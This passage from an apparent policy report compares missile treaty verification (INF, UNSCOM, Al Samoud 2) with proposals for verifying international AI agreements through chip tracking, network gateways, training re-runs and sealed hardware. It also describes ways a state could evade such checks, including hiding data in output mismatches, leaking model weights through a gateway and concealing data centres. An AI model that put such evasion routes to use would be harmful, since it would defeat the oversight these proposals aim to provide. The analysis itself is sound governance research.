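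Far fewer chips reached China than the US had approved. China was issuing its own import licences case by case, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Chinese buyers had to keep most of the chips the US allowed them outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter and then stopped, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

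### Closing the rental gap

The US Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities (2026)*, a note by the law firm Wiley. A company in Beijing could therefore train a model on restricted chips in Malaysia without importing them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,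 where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the shipments.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold for a large amount is a total TPP of 12 million at one data centre or several linked ones. For the H200, that comes to about 760 chips:

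12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier training example, 760 chips would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The American limit is therefore low enough to cover any serious attempt to train a frontier model at one site. A company could still rent fewer chips from each of several unconnected data centres, but would struggle to combine them for a single large run.

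The new rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and then starts renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, it needs a licence at that point. This is better than relying on a single promise made at the time of sale, but the rule still relies on the seller and the data centre to find out who the customer is and who owns it.

Older rules on military use depend on the same kind of knowledge. An American exporter needs a licence for many goods if it knows that a buyer in China will use them for military purposes. In May 2025 the bureau warned that this approach could extend to chips used to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller is not supposed to ignore obvious signs, but a careful buyer will avoid giving any.

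### Smuggling

Some buyers have ignored the rules altogether. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, partly by replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The prosecutors announced the case on the day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China.

*NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University* (Leong, 2026) describes procurement records showing that a Chinese university closely tied to military research had acquired H200s. American officials are also looking into Megaspeed, a company that reportedly bought $12 billion worth of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

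Estimates of the total vary widely. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites a much larger estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis, of restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts. Meta's data centre, described earlier, has about 1.8 kilowatts of supply per chip, and at that rate 1.5 gigawatts would power about 830,000 chips. The 1.5-gigawatt figure comes from a single firm, and a government planning an agreement would want to see how the firm arrived at it.

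If even half of that is right, supply controls have not kept advanced chips out of China, though they may have made the chips more expensive and harder to service, much as Harvey expected for missiles.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, so inspectors could visit a data centre and check whether the chips were there. Exporters already report some of this to the bureau. No government is known to keep a complete public or international registry, and one set up now would begin after millions of chips had already been sold, some of them several times.

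Location checks could help to keep a registry up to date. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a thousandth of a second, so a reply that takes 10 thousandths of a second can have come from no more than 1,000 km away:

200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km

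If a chip replies fast enough to a server in Singapore, it cannot be in mainland China, since even the island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The main weakness is the chip's secret key, because anyone who extracted it could send the chip to China and use another machine in Singapore to reply in its place.

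The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. Nvidia said that December that it had built optional location-checking software for its customers. Optional checks will mostly confirm the location of chips whose owners have nothing to hide, so requiring the checks matters more than having the software.

A chip's location also doesn't show how it is used. A chip that never leaves Singapore can still train a model for a company in China, so location checks and the rental rule each cover a gap the other leaves.

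### What an end-use promise means for a chip

An engineer can judge from a rocket engine's propellant and thrust whether it suits a missile. A chip has no features that reveal its use in this way, but the November rule still relies partly on use. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what people see on shopping and social media sites, because the bureau does not think they pose the same threat.

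Anyone checking that exemption would have to confirm that the chips ran only a recommender system for as long as the data centre operated. Power readings might reveal undeclared training, but they would not show whether the recommender was choosing videos for shoppers or intelligence reports for analysts.

Even if a buyer keeps its promise to use AI chips only for civilian work, an army may still benefit from them. Alibaba, for example, has often published the weights of its Qwen models. If it did the same with a model trained on chips reserved for civilian work, an army could download the model, much as Chinese military researchers did with Meta's Llama.

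Promises about where a chip is, how many others it is connected to, or who can log in to it are easier to check than promises about what it is used for. They can limit how much computing power a rival controls, but they cannot ensure that the rival uses it only for civilian purposes.

| | Rocket engine | AI chip | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the buyer copy it? | After years of work | Only with an advanced chip industry | Within minutes |
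| How long does it last? | Usually one flight | Several years | Indefinitely |
| Does its design limit its use? | Partly | Hardly at all | Hardly, and fine-tuning can change it |
| What can the supplier check later? | Numbers of engines and launches | Location and numbers, if the owner cooperates | Nothing about a copy outside its control |

### Model weights

Model weights are much harder to control than either engines or chips. A model with 1 trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Over a fast connection of 10 billion bits a second, copying it takes about 13 minutes:

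(10^12 × 8) / 10^10 = 800 seconds

A copy of a model's weights does not pass through customs, and it needs no spare parts or maintenance from the original developer. A supplier who regrets selling a rocket engine can refuse to sell another, but nobody can recall model weights, and anyone who has a copy can make more.

The United States came close to controlling exports of model weights. A January 2025 rule created an export classification for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government never enforced the rule, and Morrison Foerster notes that a November 2026 rule removed the classification.

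An AI developer can keep its weights on its own machines and sell only access, much as Russia sold India finished rocket engines but withheld the technology to make them. The developer can then cut off a customer that breaks its terms. This protection lasts only until someone steals the weights or another developer publishes the weights of a model that is about as good.

The best models with published weights now come from Chinese companies, and they trail the strongest public models by only a few months. Keeping weights secret therefore delays a rival by months, whereas India took about two decades to fly its own cryogenic engine successfully. The shorter delay can still be useful. A company that discovers its new model is good at breaking into common software, for example, could get the flaws fixed before everyone has a comparable model. But keeping weights secret does very little to keep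 AI out of armies.

An army with a copy of the weights needs only a few chips to run them. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, just about enough to hold the trillion-weight model, while training it might take 50,000 chips. Under the November rule, a Chinese company could rent up to about 760 chips, enough to run about 95 copies, without anyone needing a licence. Chip controls can therefore limit how many copies an army runs and how heavily it uses them, but they can't prevent it from having the model.

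## Inspecting missile factories and launch sites

Export controls can do little about a country that already builds its own rockets. Inspectors have to visit its factories, bases and launch sites to find out what it builds, and few governments welcome such visits. Inspectors made them under a treaty the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated as equals, and under terms the UN Security Council imposed on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

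### The SS-20 and the SS-25

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. In a chapter of Podvig's study, Amy Woolf explains that a complete ban made verification simpler. After the three years allowed for destroying the missiles, finding one anywhere would prove a violation, so neither side had to keep a running count.

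Each government first gave the other a list of its missiles, their dimensions and weights, and the sites that held them. Inspectors visited the sites to check the lists and watched crews destroy the missiles. For 13 years they could also return to listed sites at less than 24 hours' notice. They had no right to visit any other site, so they could have missed a secret store. But Woolf argues that to be useful, a hidden force would have needed support equipment and flight tests, which satellites might have detected.

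The Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20 missiles, which carried three warheads each, but could keep the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one warhead. The two had similar first stages and travelled in sealed canisters on large trucks. The same factory, at Votkinsk, assembled both. The United States therefore needed a way to make sure no SS-20s were hidden among the SS-25s.

At the bases, inspectors could use neutron detectors. The plutonium in a warhead emits neutrons, and some of them pass through the canister wall. Three warheads give a different reading from one, so inspectors could compare a canister's reading with reference readings from the two types of missile.

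New missiles left the factory without their warheads, so neutron detectors were no use there. Every vehicle large enough to hold an SS-20, or its longest stage, had to leave through one gate in the perimeter fence, which American inspectors watched around the clock. They measured the vehicles and used an X-ray machine to check the size of the missile's second stage, which differed between the two types. Soviet inspectors watched the gate of a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

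The inspectors could also open eight vehicles a year without warning. Suppose 80 suitable vehicles left the factory in a year and ten of them carried banned missiles. By opening eight at random, the inspectors would have had about a 67% chance of finding at least one banned missile. If only one vehicle carried a banned missile, the chance would have been 10%, but sneaking out a single missile would hardly have been worth the risk of being caught.

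The neutron detectors and the X-ray machine relied on physical differences that Soviet engineers had built into the missiles for their own reasons. Neither measured a missile's range or purpose. If both missile types had carried three warheads and had second stages of the same size, inspectors could not have told them apart with these instruments, however much access they had.

Governments can sometimes agree to mark weapons that look alike. START I required new types of missile to look different from old ones, but Russia's RS-24 was almost identical to its predecessor. The solution, described in Christine Parthemore's chapter in Podvig's study, was to paint a mark on the launch trucks and attach a red box to the missile containers. These labels help inspectors count declared missiles, but a country that wanted to cheat could leave them off.

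### Policing a range limit in Iraq

Resolution 687, which the Security Council adopted in April 1991, required Iraq to give up all ballistic missiles with ranges above 150 km and the factories that made them. Iraq could keep shorter-range missiles, so its engineers could go on making solid motors, testing liquid-fuel engines and improving guidance systems. Much of this work would also help them build a longer-range missile.

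Timothy McCarthy, who later became a missile inspector in Iraq, described the first two years of inspections there in a chapter of Hayes. The inspectors belonged to the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which reported directly to the Security Council. They had the right to visit any site in Iraq without notice and fly over the whole country. Iraq had to declare its missiles with ranges above 50 km, including any it could modify to fly that far, so that inspectors could watch them well before they approached the limit. UNSCOM could also seize banned equipment and have it destroyed.

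UNSCOM had about 140 staff, including 84 in Baghdad and 24 in Bahrain. Many of them flew helicopters, maintained equipment or destroyed chemical weapons. Its analysis unit had only two missile specialists, who never had time to write a full assessment of Iraq's missile programme. UNSCOM borrowed experts from governments for the inspections, and 772 people from 38 countries had taken part by 1993.

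From May 1991 to the end of 1992, UNSCOM's operations cost $26.4 million, nearly two-thirds of it for travel. UNSCOM expected to need another $45 million for 1993. One nine-day missile inspection with 35 people cost just over $400,000. McCarthy put the cost of the first 16 missile inspections at about $7.2 million, although 16 times $400,000 is $6.4 million. Both totals understate the full cost, because governments paid the salaries of most of the people they lent and provided aircraft and other equipment. The inspections still cost far less than a long-range missile programme, which Hayes's introduction estimates at about $400 million a year.

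In January 1993 UNSCOM began monitoring Iraq's main missile research centre, Ibn al-Haytham. For 60 days, at least one of three inspectors was there at all times. They could look in any desk or computer file and question the engineers at length, and they learned the workers' schedules and the state of each prototype. UNSCOM then extended the monitoring to 11 sites, focusing mainly on guidance and solid motors. In later years inspectors also watched tests and tagged permitted missiles so they could check whether Iraq had modified them.

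UNSCOM also set two rules that were easier to check than range. In 1994 it told Iraq to keep the diameter of its missiles below 600 mm, and in 1997 it prohibited the use of certain anti-aircraft missile engines in ballistic missiles. An inspector can check a diameter with a tape measure. The diameter matters because it limits how much propellant a missile of a given length can hold. A tank 760 mm wide holds about 60% more than one of the same length that is 600 mm wide:

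(760 / 600)² ≈ 1.6

### The Al Samoud 2

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UN inspectors did not return until November 2002. While they were away, Iraq developed the Al Samoud 2, a liquid-fuel missile 760 mm in diameter with an engine from a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. Both the diameter and the engine broke UNSCOM's rules. Iraq itself reported that 13 of 40 test flights had gone further than 150 km, the longest reaching 183 km.

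Iraq said the test missiles had flown too far because they were lighter than the finished weapon, since they did not carry all of its guidance equipment and payload. In February 2003 UNMOVIC, the inspection body that had replaced UNSCOM, put the question to a panel of missile experts from several countries. Using Iraq's data, the panel unanimously concluded that both versions of the Al Samoud 2 could fly more than 150 km. It wanted more data before judging another missile, the solid-fuel Al Fatah, which had flown 161 km.

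Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, ordered Iraq to start destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles by 1 March. Iraq met the deadline and had destroyed about 70 missiles under supervision by the time the inspectors withdrew on 18 March, two days before the American-led invasion began.

### How small changes alter a missile's range

Iraq's explanation was physically plausible, as an invented missile of roughly similar size shows. Suppose it has an empty mass of 500 kg, a payload of 300 kg and 1,000 kg of propellant, and that its exhaust speed is 2,300 m/s. Gravity and air resistance take 660 m/s off its final speed:

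2,300 × ln(1,800 / 800) − 660 ≈ 1,205 m/s

Ignoring the curve of the Earth and the height at which the engine stops, the range is the square of this speed divided by the strength of gravity:

1,205² / 9.81 ≈ 148,000 m, or 148 km

This missile is just within the limit. The table shows what happens after one change at a time, if nothing else changes.

| Change | Approximate range |
|---|---|
| None | 148 km |
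| Payload cut from 300 kg to 225 kg | 181 km |
| 10% more propellant | 180 km |
| Engine with a 5% faster exhaust | 172 km |
| Engine stopped 2 seconds early in a 60-second burn | 126 km |

A payload only 75 kg lighter could therefore explain a flight of about 180 km. But this does not make the missile legal, because an army could also fit a lighter warhead. Resolution 687 set a maximum range without specifying a payload, which made this argument possible. Iraq had a much weaker justification for the missile's diameter.

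Range is also hard to define because "payload" is ambiguous, as Markus Schiller points out in Podvig's study. It can mean only the explosive, or everything on top of the rocket, including the heat shield and guidance equipment. Liquid-fuel missiles normally fly with about 5% of their tank space empty and keep some propellant in reserve. Crews could extend the range by filling part of the empty space or burning the reserve, although running out of propellant could wreck the engine.

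A country can also make a missile's range look shorter in tests by adding dead weight, sending the missile on an unusually high or low path, or stopping the engine early. The last seconds of the burn affect range most, because the missile is lightest then and gains speed fastest.

Cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft, are harder to judge from outside. In Schiller's example, the owner of a 1.2-tonne missile with 400 kg of fuel could add another 100 kg by using about 60 cm of space inside the body, without changing the missile's outward appearance. Inspectors would need to see the fuel tank to know how far such a missile could fly.

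Schiller wants countries to share performance figures for ballistic missiles, including launch weight, the type and amount of propellant, and how fast and for how long the engine burns it. START I used a fixed distance of 11,000 km to measure how much weight new intercontinental missiles could carry.

Negotiators can also decide by political agreement whether a treaty covers a missile. Soviet manuals gave the Oka missile a maximum range of 400 km, but the two governments counted it as having a range of more than 500 km under the INF Treaty, so the Soviet Union had to destroy it.

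### Proposals for inspecting space launch programmes

Podvig's study proposes four steps a state could take to show that its space programme is peaceful. The state could allow checks at its launch sites, invite observers to launches, share telemetry, and be open about any equipment for tracking objects as they re-enter the atmosphere. Ordinary satellite launches do not need such equipment. A state with a separate, secret missile factory could still take all four steps, so other governments would have to keep looking for undeclared sites.

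Peter Zimmerman, who listed the signs of a missile programme, wanted inspectors at launch sites to confirm that each rocket carried a permitted payload and had no re-entry vehicle. Lucy Stojak, also writing in Hayes, quotes an older disarmament proposal for international teams to examine every rocket and satellite before launch. A government might not want foreigners to study its reconnaissance satellites, but inspectors would need to see only enough to rule out a warhead. They would then have to watch or seal the payload until lift-off.

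Zimmerman also suggested that inspectors could tag rockets at the factory and track them until launch, which would help them notice a growing stock of unused rockets. They might also examine the guidance software to make sure the system could not quickly be adapted to steer a missile. That would be much more intrusive and probably less convincing, since engineers could write new software after the inspectors left.

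Lora Lumpe, in another chapter of Hayes, proposed a ban on flight tests of ballistic missiles. Without flight tests, a new missile would be very unreliable. Six of the eight strategic missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union first flew in the 1980s failed on their first flight. In the winter of 1965–66, a Soviet missile of a type already produced in the thousands exploded on its launch pad because of a fault that appeared only at about −30°C. Engineers had tested the engine at −20°C and −40°C but not at −30°C.

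Satellites and radars can detect long-range flight tests, so this ban would need fewer inspectors than a ban on making missiles. The difficulty would be to allow space launches without also allowing missile tests. Lumpe drew on suggestions by Robert Sherman, a specialist on arms control:

- A ban on fast re-entry and on releasing objects with the same weight and change of speed as known re-entry vehicles.
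- Inspectors would count and tag existing missile stages that a country wanted to use for satellites.
- New space launchers would have to differ from missiles in ways that others could verify, for instance by using liquid fuels that cannot be stored for long.
- Inspectors would look inside both missiles and space launchers to check their guidance systems, which Lumpe considered the hardest part.

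The main weakness of a flight-test ban is that it doesn't affect missiles that already work. Thirteen countries had imported the Soviet Scud-B, which an army could probably use with little or no testing of its own. The United States and Russia would also have had to stop their own tests, and neither showed much interest in doing so. Walter Slocombe, another American arms control specialist, warned that leaders who doubted their missiles might feel pressure to use them early or to abandon the ban. Lumpe replied that engineers mainly find ageing faults through inspections and ground tests, and that less reliable missiles would make a surprise attack less attractive.

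### Chow's case against helping new launch programmes

*Emerging National Space Launch Programs* (Chow, 1993), a RAND Corporation study requested by the US Defense Department, argued that inspections could not make these programmes safe and that most would lose money anyway. Its main example was Brazil, which was then developing a small launcher.

| Brazil's plan | Expected loss, 1992 dollars | Share of future investment recovered |
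|---|---|---|
| Small launchers only | $50 million | 35% |
| Small and larger launchers, with foreign technology | $250 million | 30% |
| Small and larger launchers, without foreign technology | $850 million | 20% |

These estimates assumed that Brazil's rockets would be as reliable as those of established suppliers, but three early American launcher families needed an average of 57 flights to reach a 75% success rate. Brazil could make a profit if it also sold missiles, mostly because other suppliers were limiting their own missile sales. Chow therefore feared that a country losing money on space launches would try to recover its losses by exporting missiles.

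Brazil's launcher never reached orbit, and an explosion at the launch site in 2003 killed 21 people. This fits Chow's pessimism about Brazil, but the market changed in ways the study did not foresee. In 2017 a single Indian rocket carried 104 satellites, nearly all of them for foreign customers. These sales show that a newer supplier can find customers, though not that India has recovered its investment. Countries also build launchers for reasons other than profit, and South Korea and Iran both wanted to launch their own military satellites.

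Chow's argument about inspections is stronger. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much uranium or plutonium enters and leaves a plant. Inspectors at a rocket factory could similarly count engines and stages, but they could not stop engineers from applying what they learn from space launchers to a permitted missile programme. If an agreement allowed missiles with ranges up to 300 km, for example, work on space launchers could make those missiles more accurate and easier to move without the country breaking any rules.

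The country could then break the agreement at short notice. Chow pointed to Iraq's Al Husayn missile, which had a range of about 600 km. Iraq first tested it on 3 August 1987 and began using it on a large scale only seven months later, firing as many as 189 at Iran between 29 February and 20 April 1988. Iraq had claimed earlier in 1987 that it had tested such a missile, but Western intelligence agencies dismissed the claims. By comparison, Chow estimated that a country with only ordinary nuclear reactors would need 18 to 24 months to extract plutonium for a bomb.

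The Al Husayn was a modified Scud, however, and Iraq already had Scuds and crews who knew how to use them. It is good evidence of how quickly a country can extend an existing missile's range, but weak evidence of how quickly it could turn a space launcher into a weapon. Chow thought that a missile with a range well above 1,000 km might take two to five years, and that even this was too short to justify helping with a launcher.

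Zimmerman and Lumpe were more hopeful, largely because they expected less of inspections. An inspected launch programme can still train missile engineers, but inspections make it harder to stockpile rockets or test warheads in secret. If a country will build a launcher with or without foreign help, an inspected programme is clearly better than an uninspected one. Chow's objection is stronger when a country cannot build a launcher without help, because the help might then create the danger that inspectors are supposed to control.

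Zimmerman and Chow also agreed that established space powers should offer other countries satellite launches on good terms, so that fewer would need their own rockets. Zimmerman was also willing to consider sharing launch technology, which Chow opposed.

### What states might accept without coercion

Much of what UNSCOM did in Iraq depended on Iraq's defeat. The Security Council imposed the terms, kept an embargo on Iraq's oil and could threaten force. Even so, Iraq refused to accept the long-term monitoring plan until November 1993, about two years after the Council approved it. McCarthy expected that inspectors under a negotiated agreement would have no right to seize or destroy equipment and would have to agree on their procedures with the inspected countries in advance.

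Inspectors would also need to use intelligence differently. UNSCOM relied on governments, especially the United States, for tips about where to look. According to one former inspector, two governments that provided transport and other support expected to hear directly from inspectors as they left Iraq. A country that joined an agreement voluntarily would have good reason to object if inspections gave its rivals private information about its defences.

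Cost would be less of an obstacle. McCarthy estimated that inspections for a worldwide ban on missiles with ranges above 100 km would cost about $94 million a year, excluding headquarters and other costs. The estimate assumed eight visits a year to each of 27 countries and one or two to each of ten others.

The INF Treaty is a better guide than the Iraq inspections to what negotiating states might accept. Both sides gave up missiles and opened their sites, and the treaty specified where inspectors could go and which instruments they could use. A country with a space programme might allow inspectors to count rockets at the factory gate and check payloads before launch, particularly if it received cheaper launches or better access to technology in return. It would be much less likely to let them search every desk at its main research centre, as Iraq had to.

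## Inspecting data centres and models

An AI inspection could begin like one under the INF Treaty, with declared sites and visits to check the list. Unlike a missile, which stays the same after inspectors measure it, a chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work within hours, so inspectors would also need a record of what the chips ran and a way to test whether the record is true. To judge the models themselves, they would need a place where they could examine them without being able to steal them.

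### Finding the sites

How small a site inspectors have to find depends on what the agreement limits. A very strict draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligent AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training above 10^24 operations and monitor training above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed used in earlier examples, they would take about five years to reach the ban:

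10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centres only above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 m² but needs large cooling towers, which very few buildings that small have. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

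A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about three days, and one with 1,000 could do it in a month. Satellites are more useful for a limit of 10^26, which the larger site would need more than nine months to reach.

The 10 MW figure is based on a single open-source image classifier, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

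Sales records provide some of the information that satellites miss. The research group Epoch AI used them to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15% of the 20.2 million, partly because it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, 20 times as many as in the earlier example of a large training run.

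For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres. They also expect developers to get better at training one model across several sites, so a few small sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together exceed a limit. This tracking works well for new chips, but inspectors would depend on declarations, searches and informants for the millions already sold.

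### Counting chips and limiting their connections

Inspectors are ready to count chips but much less prepared to prove what a hostile government is using them for. To count them, inspectors would visit each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately, and Ansari also ranks on-site inspection among the measures that governments could use now. But Ansari cites an auditing framework whose most demanding level requires short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception. That level is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

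Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but the groups would exchange results too slowly to work together efficiently on a large training run. This would require only minor modifications to existing technology. Inspectors would need to check and monitor the equipment but would never have to see any code.

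Training methods keep getting better at coping with slow connections, so a bandwidth limit would become less effective over time, much as a limit on training compute would. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

### Six ways to check what the chips did

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of records and other checks. It covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months and describes six "layers" of verification.

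| Layer | What inspectors would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Logs of the chip's work | The other side may not trust the manufacturer, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on network cables | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chip |
| Physical sensors, such as power meters | An estimate of total work to compare with the declared total | Inspectors also need a trusted cluster on which to re-run samples |
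| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Leads that don't depend on cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check them |

Baker and colleagues want each layer, once complete, to be able to verify an agreement on its own, so that a cheat would have to defeat all six. The three that rely on people could start soonest. But these three are not fully independent, because a small, loyal team, which a secret military project is likely to have, could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

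Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that a cheater could evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

### Two designs for a trustworthy record

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues published in July 2025, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Training across small, scattered sites will work well, and algorithms may improve quickly. Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover even that.

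Both designs use cryptographic commitments. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that matches it. The owner of a data centre can therefore hand over the string now and keep the file secret. If inspectors later ask for the file, they can recompute the string and check that it matches the original. The owner has to commit to the record before knowing which parts the inspectors will check.

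The first design produces these strings using confidential computing, a security feature of some existing AI chips that protects data from the machine's operator and can prove which code ran. The second adds new devices to the data centre's network to calculate strings for all the traffic.

Harack and colleagues think that designing, building and installing devices outside the chip could take as little as several months of focused work, while adding a new feature inside the chip would take years. External devices are also easier for rivals to trust. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip for hidden functions without destroying it, so China would have to take the United States' word for what American chips do. A network device can use older, simpler chips, which the two sides could make or test together.

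Harack and colleagues do not think rules about work in data centres can be reliably verified today, but they expect this to be possible after about five years of serious effort.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, developed the network approach into a detailed design. All data entering or leaving a cluster would pass through a gateway, which handles outgoing data roughly as follows:

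1. The gateway overwrites the technical labels on each packet of data, because somebody could hide a message in them. The new labels have to be random, and neither side may choose them. Each side's device therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
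3. A processor supplied by the inspecting side calculates a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspectors.
4. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The owner can then confirm that no secrets are leaving with the hashes. The inspectors use splitters of their own to check the owner's equipment.

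Each side can observe what the other's processors send, so it doesn't have to trust them. The splitters have no software to tamper with.

Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random and the owner has to produce the original data at a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96

The number of checks does not grow with the size of the cluster, so the method is practical for very large clusters. However, the owner must store all the original data for as long as the agreement requires.

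The gateway would make it harder to take a model out of the cluster without leaving a trace, but it would not stop a forbidden training run inside. An army could leave the model in the cluster and send it questions, but the gateway would also record the questions and answers.

The biggest gap is that somebody could hide information in the answers. Chips often produce slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, which could carry the hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a 1-terabyte model this way in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would largely close the gap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software intended to make them repeatable.

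Nobody has yet tested the whole gateway on real hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which is cheap by the standards of arms control or AI. The gateway has to be the only way for data to leave, so inspectors would need to watch the rest of the building for other cables and transmitters.

### Re-running samples of the work

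A complete training record can still be false. An examiner can test it by taking a copy of the weights that the developer saved partway through, repeating the next stretch of training with the declared data and settings, and checking whether the result matches the next saved copy.

Random samples make it much easier to check a whole country. In the earlier example, a hidden run used 83 million of a country's 8.76 billion chip-hours, or about 0.95%. Suppose the records cover every chip-hour and the country has invented some of them to hide the run. If examiners test 315 chip-hours chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of landing on at least one false record:

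1 − 0.9905^315 ≈ 0.95

Examiners would not have to re-run the other 8.76 billion. But this works only if a false record fails the test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to pass as an open problem. A country could also record the missing hours as idle time, which would leave nothing to re-run. Power meters would help detect this, because an idle chip draws far less power than a busy one. Sampling would also miss any chip that the country never declared.

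Re-running also takes a lot of computing power. A cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need about 50 minutes to repeat one minute of the 50,000-chip run. Both sides would have to trust that cluster with some of their most valuable secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### How long the missing parts would take

Ansari sorted 20 hardware measures by how ready they are. On-site inspection, cloud companies' billing records and rough power monitoring are usable now. Chip registries are nearly ready. Counters that measure operations inside the chip, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and sealed processors that supervise the chip still need research. A system that would require several governments to sign electronically before a large run could start is speculative.

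The measures a treaty most needs are therefore generally the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. If work started at the end of 2026, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By mid-2032, at the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2024, better algorithms would have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about 300-fold.

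Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one version of the sealed processor. It would sit next to an existing AI chip and could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. Its enclosure might destroy the chip if anyone broke in. They think engineers could design and test the processor in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. Ansari's sources warn that early versions might be less secure.

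Ansari argues that breaking such hardware should cost a company more than complying, and that the hardware should show signs of damage if a government attacks it. It does not need to be tamper-proof. A well-equipped government laboratory could alter a single chip, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical. The greater danger is that a government inserts a hidden flaw during manufacturing, which would affect every chip in a production run.

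These timetables are judgements based on published proposals and interviews, not on tests against a government. They are also not fully independent of one another, because Aaron Scher is an author of three of the reports and Miles Brundage contributed to both the Baker and Harack reports.

### Examining a model on neutral ground

Records can show how much computation took place, but checking an agreement about what a model can do requires examining the model. Harack and colleagues propose that the two sides build and guard a separate data centre for this purpose. The owner brings the model, training data and code in encrypted form, and the inspecting side brings its tests. Both sides read the software that will run the tests, but neither sees the other's data.

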